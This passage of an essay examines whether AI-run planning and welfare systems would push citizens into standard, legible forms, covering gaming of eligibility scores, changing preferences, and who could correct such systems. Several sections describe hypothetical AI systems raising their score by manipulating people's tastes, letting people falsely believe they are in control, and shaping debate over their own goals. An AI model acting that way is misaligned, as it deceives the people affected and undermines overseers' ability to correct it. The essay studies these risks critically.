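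In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI has to favour the centre, pointing out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a restaurant franchise, the head office understands marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work already follows a written manual. If AI makes the head office's knowledge easy to copy, a local owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. AI also gives individuals abilities that once took a whole department, and its use has spread quickly, with 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can favour decentralization in this way, though they still expect centralization where the gains from coordination are large.

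Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. For a welfare system, his reply suggests an alternative to collecting everyone's knowledge centrally. If Ana's own AI assistant could find her a part-time carer and work out which benefits she was owed, the city would have less reason to study her household. But the comparison with a franchise doesn't extend to authority. A café owner who no longer needs the head office may be able to leave the chain, but a resident still needs the city to issue her building permit, however good her assistant is.

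### Reading lives without categories

The café model treats knowledge as something that headquarters either has or lacks. Kommers and colleagues propose that language models might also let a planner use knowledge in the form of a story instead of a number.

One of their examples is the Kula ring, a custom in which people of the Trobriand Islands crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The voyages would baffle a trade statistician who didn't know that the objects were marks of achievement and standing, like sports trophies. A city's residents could explain their own customs too, if anyone had time to read the explanations. Suppose 200,000 residents each wrote a letter about their lives, and each letter took ten minutes to read. One official would need about 33,000 hours, or nearly twenty years of full-time work, and would forget the first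 letters long before finishing. A language model could read them all without taking years or forgetting the early ones.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper and reports no experiment. Kommers and colleagues leave it to later research to determine when a model's descriptions are as good as a human expert's, and whether a computer system can act on them without discarding the context that made them useful. They do cite some early evidence that language models can tell when an innocent-sounding phrase is being used as a coded political signal, which takes some knowledge of who is speaking to whom.

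Their most concrete proposal shows how hard the second question is. Social scientists often "code" a text by defining a theme and scoring how strongly it appears, for example from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a language model could invent a suitable coding scheme for each new situation and apply it, with human experts checking a sample. This would improve on a fixed form, because the model could find themes that no official had thought to ask about, but the result would still be a number.

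Suppose the model reads the letters and creates a scale for help from neighbours. Ana swaps childcare with people she likes, while Ben relies on a neighbour he is afraid to offend, but both score 3. A planner that saw only the scores would treat the two arrangements as equally worth preserving, even though the difference is clear from the letters.

The system could instead decide each case from the letter itself. It might read about a resident's week and propose a number of hours of home help, without first assigning the resident to a category. For this kind of decision, the claim that a planner need not reduce people to categories looks sound. The reading would still be standardized, though, because a single model brings the same assumptions to every letter, whereas social workers differ in theirs. The model's assumptions also aren't written on a form where people could find them. Kommers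 and colleagues acknowledge that a project meant to free people from standardization might only make it harder to notice. A city could look for hidden standardization by having people from several communities judge a sample of the letters, then checking where the model's judgments differed from theirs.

Critics also doubt that software can detect when its categories have stopped fitting. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* says that supporters of AI planning blur different kinds of knowledge. The essay argues that a system can find regularities within the framework it was given but won't detect when that framework fails to capture what is happening. This seems right about a system that receives only completed forms. If the boxes are "employed" and "unemployed", the data don't show that Ana's childcare is unpaid work. A model that also had her letter could detect that she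 fits neither box, though its score might still leave this out.

### A simulation in which the planner won

A recent simulation appears to support planning much more strongly. Fernández Salguero generated artificial economies with 150 industries, 140 firms and ten regions, and ran three systems in each. In the first, a planner estimated what people wanted, then solved equations like those for steel and coal. In the second, an ordinary market, firms produced more when they expected a profit, and prices rose when demand exceeded supply. The third was an enhanced market with steadier prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights.

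| | Planner | Ordinary market | Enhanced market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner had the lowest average loss in all fifteen economies. The program also searched for combinations of problems, such as bad data and broken supply lines, that would make the planner do worse than the alternatives, but found none.

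Fernández Salguero then examined the program and found that several of its rules favoured the planner. The program assigned the 140 firms to industries at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all, and no firm could move into them. The planner set a production target for every industry. It also knew how much each industry needed from the others, while the firms made no use of this information. (This may have helped the markets in one respect, since their firms could produce goods without buying any materials.)

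The scoring was also uneven. The program set the planner's rights violations to zero regardless of what the planner did. The planner also had a rule to meet at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allowed, and shortages of essentials were among the most heavily weighted losses. The markets had no rationing or emergency purchasing. The fuel crisis result is therefore evidence for prioritizing essential goods, which a mixed economy can also do. Another hundred simulated economies gave the same ranking, but they came from the same program and had the same biases.

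The planner's information matters most for the knowledge problem. The planner saw demand with an error of only about 3 per cent, partly because the program gave it a summary of local conditions that were meant to be hidden from the centre. Hayek complained that economists who began with all the facts in one place "assume the problem away", and the simulation does much the same. Fernández Salguero concludes only that the program is a prototype and does not show that planning works better. He proposes giving each household and firm only the facts it could plausibly know, so that the planner would have to rely on reports, audits and delayed statistics. Running such a test with and without a language model could show how much the model adds.

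### How much standardization better models can replace

The first premise of the argument about legibility-seeking is that a system scores welfare on incomplete observations. This evidence does not refute that premise. But the argument holds only if the gaps in those observations are large enough to make changing people worth the trouble, and many of the gaps that led earlier states to standardize people are now easy to fill.

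Software can handle variety that clerks could not. It could probably match Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo, across two Florentine registers by using his village, trade and relatives, without giving him a surname. It could also convert every local *pinte* into litres, and read forty different benefits forms as easily as one. Where people's circumstances are already on record, better models can make most of this standardization unnecessary, so a planner that still standardized people would need another reason.

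A better model helps much less when nobody has recorded the facts. A database could easily store customs like those of Scott's imaginary village for every tree in a country, but someone would first have to describe them. Hayek's fleeting facts are even harder to record, because they may be out of date by the time anyone has described them. Sensors can capture some of them, such as an empty seat on a bus, but are less likely to capture that a neighbour has just fallen ill and can't mind the children tomorrow.

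A planner could still try despite these gaps. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that total central planning may be impossible, but that states with sensors and language models could still do ten times as much planning as they do now and cause significant damage. A city's welfare system would fall within that range, because it would not have to set the price of tin and would only need to know enough about its residents to move some of them.

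The remaining pressure to standardize would probably fall mostly on people the system models poorly. In the home-help example, the system stopped standardizing residents once its model left less than a sixth of the variation in their needs unexplained. Suppose the unexplained share is 5 per cent for nine residents in ten and 80 per cent for the tenth, whose life is unusual or leaves few records. The average is 12.5 per cent, which is less than a sixth. But if needs vary equally within both groups and the system decides for each group separately, it will still move the tenth resident into a standard flat and leave the other nine alone.

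Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's warning about rare cases describes people like the tenth resident. They might include recent migrants, families who work for cash, and people like Ana who depend on favours between neighbours. The system could use a language model to interview them, which would take far fewer resources than sending an official. The interviews would help only if the residents believed that they would not lose their homes by answering honestly.

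## Knowledge that changes when a planner acts on it

A resident who could lose their home by answering honestly has a reason to lie. Better models may not fix this, because the planner's actions change the facts the models learn from.

### When a score decides who gets help

*When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because the hospital offers extra care to anyone it rates as high-risk. A city that tied home help to clinic visits would create the same temptation. Suppose that in the earlier home-help example, residents who need 8 hours a week visit the clinic twice a month and those who need 12 visit four times. The city gives everyone 4 hours plus 2 for each visit, which matches their needs exactly.

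Then residents learn the rule. Half of each group has free time, and the other half is too busy to make unnecessary visits. For those with free time, making d unnecessary visits is as much trouble as losing d²/2 hours of help. Each visit earns them two hours, so their best choice is to make two. If each visit earned only one hour, they would make one. The loss is still the squared error in hours.

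| Rule | Busy, needs 8 | Free time, needs 8 | Busy, needs 12 | Free time, needs 12 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours for everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 hours plus 2 per visit, before gaming | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 hours plus 2 per visit, after gaming | 8 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 6.5 hours plus 1 per visit, after gaming | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 1.25 |

Once residents know about the rule that had been perfect, it does worse than ignoring visits. A busy resident who needs 12 hours now looks the same as one with free time who needs 8, because both visit four times. The city does better by giving visits less weight, which reduces residents' incentive to make extra visits. The best rule of this kind gives about 1.18 hours per visit, for a loss of about 1.16.

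*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a test of rules like this on 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it classed them as, for example, high earners. Many Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets credit. When the researchers disclosed how the app decided, standard models lost about 23 per cent of their predictive performance, while models that accounted for gaming lost about 8 per cent.

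To build the second kind of model, the researchers first paid people to change one habit at a time and measured how much they changed it. Texts were easier to inflate than calls. People also differed in how easily they could game the app, which was 2.5 times easier for those at the 90th percentile than for those at the 10th. But the predictions were often weak to begin with, and twelve phone habits together explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income.

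Officials can game a score too. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The national government explained the formula to local officials in 1997, and the following year a sharp jump in the number of families appeared at the cutoff. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) describes a municipality that recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in one day, all with a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them scored below the cutoff. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were trading eligibility for votes. An AI system that collected its own data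 could bypass these politicians, but some households would still have reasons to mislead it.

Households may respond less than economists fear. The Indonesian government used a census of 25 million households to target aid, and in randomly chosen provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, compares those provinces with the rest. Six months after the census, households in the provinces with the extra questions reported fewer televisions in a separate survey. Björkegren and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study that put the drop at 16 per cent. The drop then faded. Some people had hidden a television, but television sales never changed, so there was no sign that they had gone without one.

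Even modest gaming could give a planner a reason to seek legibility. Under the best rule in the clinic example, gaming leaves about 29 per cent of the variation in needs unexplained, compared with the roughly 17 per cent at which the earlier system began moving residents into standard flats. The city could also stop the gaming by requiring a nurse to approve every visit in advance. The count of visits would become accurate again, but a frightened resident could no longer walk in without approval.

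### What honest answers cost

Neighbours often know things about one another that no record contains. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank their peers, then gave grants of 100 US dollars to a randomly chosen third of the owners. The average return was 9.4 per cent a month, but it was between 24 and 30 per cent for owners whose peers had ranked them in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

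VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* describes an experiment in which researchers told half the respondents that their rankings would influence who got a grant. These respondents favoured their friends and family. Having respondents give their rankings in front of others, and paying them small amounts when their rankings agreed with the community's consensus, helped to correct this. Both measures have drawbacks for a welfare system. A person with unusual needs may not want to describe them in public, and payments for agreement discourage people from reporting what only they have noticed.

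Economists have also designed rules that make honesty each person's best choice. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must decide whether to keep a shared garden or turn it into a car park. The garden is worth 6 to Ana, while the car park is worth 3 to Ben and 2 to Carla. Each person states a value, the option with the larger total wins, and anyone whose answer changes the result pays an amount equal to the others' loss. The garden wins by 6 to 5, so Ana pays 5. She would pay the same if she claimed 100, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If she claimed only 4, she would avoid paying 5 but lose a garden worth 6 to her.

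This rule, known as the pivotal mechanism, encourages honesty but has drawbacks. Ana needs 5 to spare, so the rule favours people with money. The city can't pass her payment on to Ben and Carla, because they would then gain by inflating their claims. They could also collude by each claiming 7. The car park would then win even if one of their claims were removed, so neither would have to pay. The rule also assumes that Ana knows what the garden is worth to her before she has lost it.

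The Market Designer blog post *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022) points out that such mechanisms can be cumbersome to run and difficult to explain. AI could help by explaining the rules to each resident and calculating the payments, but it could not enable poor residents to pay or stop neighbours from colluding.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Even people who answer honestly can't tell a planner what nobody knows yet. In 1910, a planner could not have learned from a survey how shoppers would respond to self-service grocery stores, because hardly anyone had shopped in one. The same is true of many new products, methods and ways of living, whose value people learn only by trying them.

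The simulation in which a planner outperformed two markets left this problem out. Each industry used fixed amounts of steel, coal and other inputs, so no firm could discover a cheaper method. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the planning debate also concerns novelty and that the simulation did not give the planner and the markets a common discovery problem.

Finding better ways of doing things depends on variety. Suppose ten neighbourhoods each organize care for old people in their own way, and the results follow a bell curve with an average of 10 units of welfare and a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of 2. The best of the ten will score about 13.1 on average, and the other nine can copy it. If the city had first made the neighbourhoods more alike by halving the differences between them, the best would score only about 11.5. Even with a hundred neighbourhoods, the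 best in the more uniform city would score about 12.5, less than the best of ten in the varied one.

AI agents could create variety deliberately. They could invent methods that no resident had thought of, test them in simulation, and assign the promising ones to neighbourhoods at random for a fair comparison. With a hundred neighbourhoods and the original variety, the best method would score about 15. A city that ran such trials might discover more than it would by leaving people alone, even if it standardized everything else.

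But some trials can't be hurried. It takes about twenty years to see how a new way of raising children turns out, and a simulation can show only the reactions that its designers or its training data allow for. The system would also judge each trial by its own score. If the score counted falls but not loneliness, the agents would discard a method that made old people less lonely but slightly more likely to fall. People who try something in their own lives can notice benefits they weren't looking for and usually stop if it goes badly.

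Whether a system protects variety depends on its reward, just as the agents' reward determined whether they watched moving particles or froze them. A planner that valued future discoveries would have a reason to let neighbourhoods differ. If officials judged the planner by each year's results, it would count the savings from uniformity immediately and might never count the discoveries it had prevented.

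### Making people easier to satisfy

A policy can also change what people want, and so change the planner's target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures score 100 in total. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds.

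Such a system can raise its score by changing people's tastes, without improving anything else in their lives. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model people whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike each time they are shown one. A person's liking for an item runs from −1 to 1. Suppose someone starts with a liking of 0.1, and the step size, which controls how far each showing moves their taste, is also 0.1. Their liking is 0.56 after 20 showings and 0.98 after 40. The recommender only has to find one item the person likes slightly and keep showing it.

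If tastes in housing worked this way, a city could build one kind of flat and wait. Residents who slightly liked the flats would come to love them, but those who slightly disliked them would come to hate them. This could be legibility-seeking if the city didn't know residents' tastes and made them converge on something it already offered. A city that knew everyone's tastes and could build each person a matching home would get the highest score immediately and gain nothing by changing anyone. But if it could afford only a few kinds of flat, it would gain from changing people even if it knew their tastes perfectly, because the change would make them easier to satisfy rather than easier to predict.

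Real people also get bored, which limits how far repetition can go. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can keep a person's tastes almost unchanged by offering a mix of items that pull them in different directions. To do this, the recommender needs a varied enough collection and a good estimate of the person's original tastes, which it can sometimes learn from their reactions.

Preserving people's original tastes isn't always right either. If Bob had been a believer from the start, a system that judged everything by his original preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each can either encourage harmful influence or make a system so cautious that it often does nothing. Ratings alone can't determine which preferences should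 count, because someone who dreads their first swimming lesson and then loves to swim could have the same ratings as Bob.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that comes with a commitment people hold knowingly, endorse on reflection and remain free to revise. By this standard, the swimmer's new preference seems better than Bob's. But a system that asked people whether they endorsed their new lives would face the same problem, because it could also influence their answers.

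A planner that allows for changing tastes may also have to overrule everyone. Suppose every resident values a year of driving at 6 and a year of taking trams at 5, but would value each further year of trams at 8 after the first. Over three years, driving is worth 18 to each resident and trams are worth 21. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences (2020)* acknowledges that the best long-run policy will often choose an option that every member of the group currently likes less. This makes sense if the forecast is right, but a system that was wrong about the trams could also dismiss unanimous opposition as a taste that people would soon lose.

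### Changing people and learning from them

A planner that changes people may also find it harder to learn about them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann and colleagues consider a model that trains on a sample of people who react to its predictions. A navigation company might, for example, test a model on drivers in San Francisco before using it across the whole Bay Area. The researchers prove an upper limit on how much worse the model could do on the wider population than the best model of the same type. If only the people in the sample react, the limit has roughly the form

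limit = sampling error + A × (m/n)^(1/p).

Here n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number who change in any one round. The exponent depends on p, which defines the measure of distance between two populations. A depends on how strongly people react and how many times the developer has retrained the model. If reactions are strong enough, A grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but the other term shrinks only if a smaller share of people react. When p is 2, cutting that share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent halves the term. Another theorem gives a similar limit when the rest of the population also reacts.

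The proofs depend on three main assumptions. A small change in the model or the population must cause only a proportionately small change in the next population. The model's error must vary smoothly with the data and the model's settings. The error must also be strongly convex in those settings, which means it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. Large neural networks generally don't meet this last condition, so the theorems don't cover them.

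The researchers prove a trade-off between changing people and having a guarantee about what the model has learned. When more people react, the upper limit on the error rises, but the actual error may not. In the worst case, people in the sample behave just as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite. For example, San Francisco drivers might follow the app's forecasts while drivers elsewhere do whatever makes the forecasts wrong. Most populations are unlikely to be this extreme.

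The researchers illustrate the theory with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3 per cent) had changed in at least one recorded respect. The theory then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's error on the wider population will exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3, of which about 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from people's reactions. This guarantee is quite loose, since a forecaster who gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale. In a partly simulated example, the limit on the extra error rose as the employment agency sent more people to job training, which the researchers assumed always worked.

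Rodemann and colleagues also use data from people who have already reacted. These data show how many people tend to respond, which improves the estimate of what will happen when the model reaches everyone else. They recommend keeping the original model, which was trained on data collected before people reacted, and using the later data to estimate the size of the reaction.

A planner could still gain by standardizing people. The theory allows for people changing in unknown ways, but a planner that moves everyone into identical flats can predict fairly well how their needs will change. Its old data would become less useful, but it would also have less to learn about them.

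### A problem that no algorithm can solve

Some critics of planning go further and argue that no computer could solve the problem even with all the facts. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) restates Mises's theory of human action as axioms in formal logic. It proves several propositions of Austrian economics from these axioms, including that choices have opportunity costs, and uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, to show that the axioms are consistent. The paper also announces that the problem of economic calculation is undecidable, but this is a plan for future research, and neither the paper nor the accompanying Lean file contains a proof.

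*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading (2026)* explains that a problem is undecidable if no algorithm can always finish with a correct yes or no. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Komendarczyk and colleagues propose to represent every possible program as a model economy. The planner asks whether any feasible allocation would achieve a chosen target. An algorithm that could answer this for every such economy would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

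This seems plausible, since economies that can imitate any computer should have the same limits as computers. But it would matter little to a city. The result would rule out a single algorithm that answers the question for every possible economy, and a city has only one economy, with a budget and a deadline. If it has a finite list of plans and can work out what each would do by the deadline, an algorithm could in principle check them all.

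Checking every possible plan may still take far too long. With 300 separate yes-or-no decisions, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ plans, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Undecidability and Intractability in Social Sciences* distinguishes problems like this, which an algorithm could solve given enough time and memory, from those that no algorithm can solve. Planners can usually settle for a good plan without proving it is the best. Similarly, engineers test software even though no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

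Undecidability affects markets as well as planning. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a trading program will eventually make a profit, yet people still trade. The planner in the proposed result also already has a full description of the economy, so the result doesn't address Hayek's problem of how a planner could obtain one.

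### Citizens with AI agents of their own

People may also use AI to respond to the planner. In Colombia, the jump at the cutoff appeared within about a year of officials learning the formula. An AI agent could read a published rule and advise its user on how to respond the same day.

Easier gaming doesn't always make people harder to understand. Suppose every resident in the clinic example had an agent that arranged visits and made them as easy as they had been for people with free time. Everyone would then make two extra visits. Residents who needed 8 hours would visit four times, those who needed 12 would visit six times, and the city could match their needs by giving 2 hours per visit and nothing else. The extra visits would waste everyone's time, but the count would be informative again. It was misleading before because only some people could game it. But if agents could fake visits with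 almost no effort, everyone might report the most the clinic would accept, and the city would learn nothing from the count.

Agents could also make people easier to model. If most residents used one of a few commercial systems, the city could run the same systems to predict how people would respond to a new rule. They could also help people who struggle with forms describe their needs accurately. But an agent that works for Ana would have reason to present her case as favourably as possible, and the city's language model might mistake a persuasive account for a true one.

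Changes in how people live might be harder for the planner to keep up with. Ana swaps childcare with a couple of neighbours because organizing more would take too much effort. Her agent could arrange swaps among thirty households and change them every week. Such arrangements might benefit the people in them and give everyone else new ideas, but they would make last month's records a poor guide to this month's needs. The planner's models might or might not improve faster than these arrangements multiplied. A city could find out by giving agents to a random group of residents and measuring whether a fixed model became worse at predicting their needs.

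If it did, the city would have a new reason to seek legibility. It could require everyone to use the same approved agent, which would describe their needs in a standard way and arrange only the kinds of childcare that the city's model could represent.

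## Who could correct such a system

The argument's fifth premise is that nobody corrects the system in time. Correction requires somebody who notices the harm, wants to stop it and has the power to do so. A city that made everyone use one approved agent, for example, could keep the rule only until somebody forced it to back down. In the disasters Scott studied, the state had full coercive power and the people were too weak to resist. The premise therefore depends on whether AI could create those two conditions, even in a country that now holds free elections.

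### Why governments need their citizens

Governments listen to people partly because of elections, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on their neighbours may refuse.

AI could remove much of this need. If AI systems did most of the work, states would raise much of their money from the profits those systems generate, and software could replace clerks, inspectors and eventually soldiers. Governments would then lose little by ignoring the public. Agencies would automate to save money, and countries to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any AI system seeks power or disobeys its instructions. The early results might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption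 and better public services, while citizens gradually lost the ability to change anything.

The closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how this affects politics. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2008) followed individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. A later study by Haber and Menaldo, which Andersen and Ross summarize, covered 1800 to 2006 and reached the same conclusion. The comparison therefore makes the worry plausible but doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

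Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument. Most have stopped working, yet democratic governments are usually reluctant to cut their pensions, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks this kind of shared risk keeps welfare systems going. If a few people owned the AI systems and nobody else had useful work, the owners could no longer imagine needing the same help. Leicht expects institutions to survive for some time out of habit and then decay, by which point people would lack the leverage to rebuild them. If so, a city might be able to correct a welfare system only while it still seemed to work well.

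Labour may also keep some of its value. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* notes that the chart of collapsing wages in *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes a limit to how complex useful tasks can be. Without that limit, people keep their share of income, at least at first. *What will remain for people to do* argues that humans could still have work even if AI were more productive at every task, partly because people want a human to make certain moral judgments. A human who has to approve each eviction can refuse, but a few such jobs would give the public much less leverage than a general strike does.

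Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario treats people as onlookers. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but omits feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests and new political parties. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organize, but acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest.

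### Seeing and enforcing

Some evidence supports that expectation. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They report in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Many governments could be tempted, since 41 per cent of the world's population live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, according to V-Dem Project figures cited by Kaire (2026).

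*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers who rely on surveillance must either miss more of their opponents or flag more innocent people. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 protest organizers. A system that flags 90 per cent of the organizers and 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 900 organizers and about 10,000 other people, whose families and friends then have a new grievance. A stricter threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss half the organizers. The paper describes China as swinging between tightening and sudden loosening because of this tradeoff.

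Rulers also need people to act on what the cameras show. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) stresses that the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Their disobedience protects citizens less well from a welfare system than from a police state. The city can move tenants into standard flats without sending anyone to their doors, by no longer paying rent support for any other kind of home. Software can do that without any official's consent. A system that controls people's income may therefore be able to impose a plan with very little of the coercion in Scott's account.

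### Correcting the category but not the goal

Resistance also depends on whether people understand what the authority is doing to them. Under a bureaucracy, people usually know the category an official has put them in. They can accept it, dispute it or organize with others in it, and officials sometimes change the category in response. Farrell and Fourcade argue that algorithms replace this visible exchange with one that people don't notice. The software assigns people to groups, tracks their reactions and constantly reassigns them, without anyone having to complain.

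This is a kind of correction, and in some ways it works better than the old one, since democratic governments often ignored complaints from people with little influence. But it corrects only how the software pursues its goal. However well the software came to describe Ana, she could change the goal itself only by persuading whoever set it.

After laws banned open discrimination by race and sex, American lenders moved from excluding whole neighbourhoods to scoring individuals, which shows that even a reform can make collective resistance harder. Farrell and Fourcade add that the internet helps people mobilize quickly but makes the resulting movements less stable. A city could make collective complaints easier by publishing which groups of residents its system had moved and what those residents said about it afterwards.

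### A tax system that optimizes itself

Even with good feedback, people could correct a system only if they could agree on what it should do. Jakob Mökander and Ralph Schroeder explore this in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* by imagining a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system design its taxes. The AI Economist did something similar in a simulated economy, but the imagined system would change real taxes automatically.

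Policymakers would first make three choices:

1. the goal, which might combine measures of inequality in income and in wealth;
2. the levers, meaning which taxes, rates, exemptions and credits the system may change;
3. the data, which would have to show how individuals respond to each change.

The system would then try out taxes on the population, observe the results and revise its policy indefinitely. The results of policy experiments often don't apply in another country or decade, but this system would avoid that problem by learning from the same people it taxed and detecting when they changed. Policymakers could limit the damage from mistakes by letting it control only a few policy settings. They could also add a constraint, such as protecting the worst-off, to stop it from making everyone equally poor.

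Data would be the largest obstacle. Every financial transaction would have to be digital and linked to a central system, which is not yet true even in Sweden, where most people can file a tax return with one click on a phone. A government that abolished cash to help the optimizer learn would itself be seeking legibility. The available data could also influence the optimizer's goal, because governments have better records of how much money people have than of what they do with it.

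Mökander and Schroeder think such a system would displace three political values even if it worked perfectly. It would pursue equality at the expense of other aims, such as people's freedom to use their own resources as they choose. Citizens who now regard tax as something they owe one another would become experimental subjects whose behaviour the state adjusts. And because the system would learn to shape people's preferences, it would influence the goals they were supposed to choose for it.

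Adding these values to the score might not protect them. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that maximizes a social welfare function in which people's sense of agency counts. The system could satisfy this requirement by letting people believe they were in charge, much as a parent loses a game to a child on purpose. A survey asking residents whether they felt in control would then not reveal that they weren't.

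But an explicit goal has a political advantage, which Mökander and Schroeder consider the most important benefit of such systems. Few voters can follow the details of tax law, but most can discuss whether taxes should favour the worst-off or raise the total. In the earlier example of two policies, Ana, Ben and Carla could vote on whether their city should maximize the sum of their scores or the lowest one. If the formula were published, Ana could also see that it left out gardens and complain. She couldn't do this if officials followed unstated habits or a language model weighed her case in a way nobody had written down. The advantage is greatest before the system starts work, because a system that shapes preferences will eventually influence the debate about its own goal.

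### When accountability favours what can be counted

Mökander and Schroeder warn that the usual demand for fair, transparent and accountable public AI systems may strengthen the tendency it is meant to restrain. In their view, the demand and the optimizer both rest on the assumption that social life can be calculated.

Suppose a city's AI system reads residents' letters and decides how much home help each of them needs. To check whether it treats similar people alike, an auditor has to decide who counts as similar, and the easiest way is to record the same few facts about everyone. The city then tells the system to base its decisions on those facts, because it can defend such decisions in court. This makes the decisions more accountable, but it also reduces residents to a standard set of facts, and the system ignores anything else in their letters, such as what a resident wrote about her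 neighbours.

Mökander and Schroeder's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. The argument applies to some forms of accountability more than others. A statistical audit needs comparable cases, but a hearing lets Ana explain in her own words why the decision was wrong. Hearings take much longer, so a city might hold them for residents who appeal and a random sample of others. The city would still need audits, since a hearing about one person rarely reveals that a system discriminates against thousands.

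The same tension affects officials' discretion. Sparks and Jayaram, whose work Mökander and Schroeder discuss, favour automation because it frees people from the whims of individual officials. Mökander and Schroeder agree that this is a benefit but add that inconsistent enforcement has always softened the effect of laws. For example, a clerk who accepts a form two days late bends a rule that may have been too harsh. Software that enforced the rule every time would treat everyone equally, and people might discover that they had never really wanted it. The city might repeal the rule if enough of them complained, but otherwise they would have lost the clerk's kindness without gaining anything.

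### Charging the system for changing people

Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Restraining a single welfare system is a smaller problem, and one way to do it is to penalize the system for every change it causes in people. The penalty makes it less likely that premise 3 holds, which says that changing people is often easier than learning about them.

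In the home-help example without a model, moving residents into standard flats raised the score by 2.5 per resident, so any charge above 2.5 would prevent it. But the same charge would apply to policies that change people for the better. The table adds two invented examples, a vaccination campaign and a reading course for adults, in which people also gain confidence and pleasure that the score leaves out.

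| Policy | Gain in score | True gain | Score after a charge of 1.5 | Score after a charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flats | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Vaccination | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Reading course | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | −2 |

The lower charge permits the harmful policy and blocks the best one, while the higher charge blocks all three. No single charge gets every case right, because it would have to be above 2.5 to block the flats and below 1 to allow the reading course. A charge proportional to the size of the change could make things worse, because learning to read probably changes a person more than moving house does.

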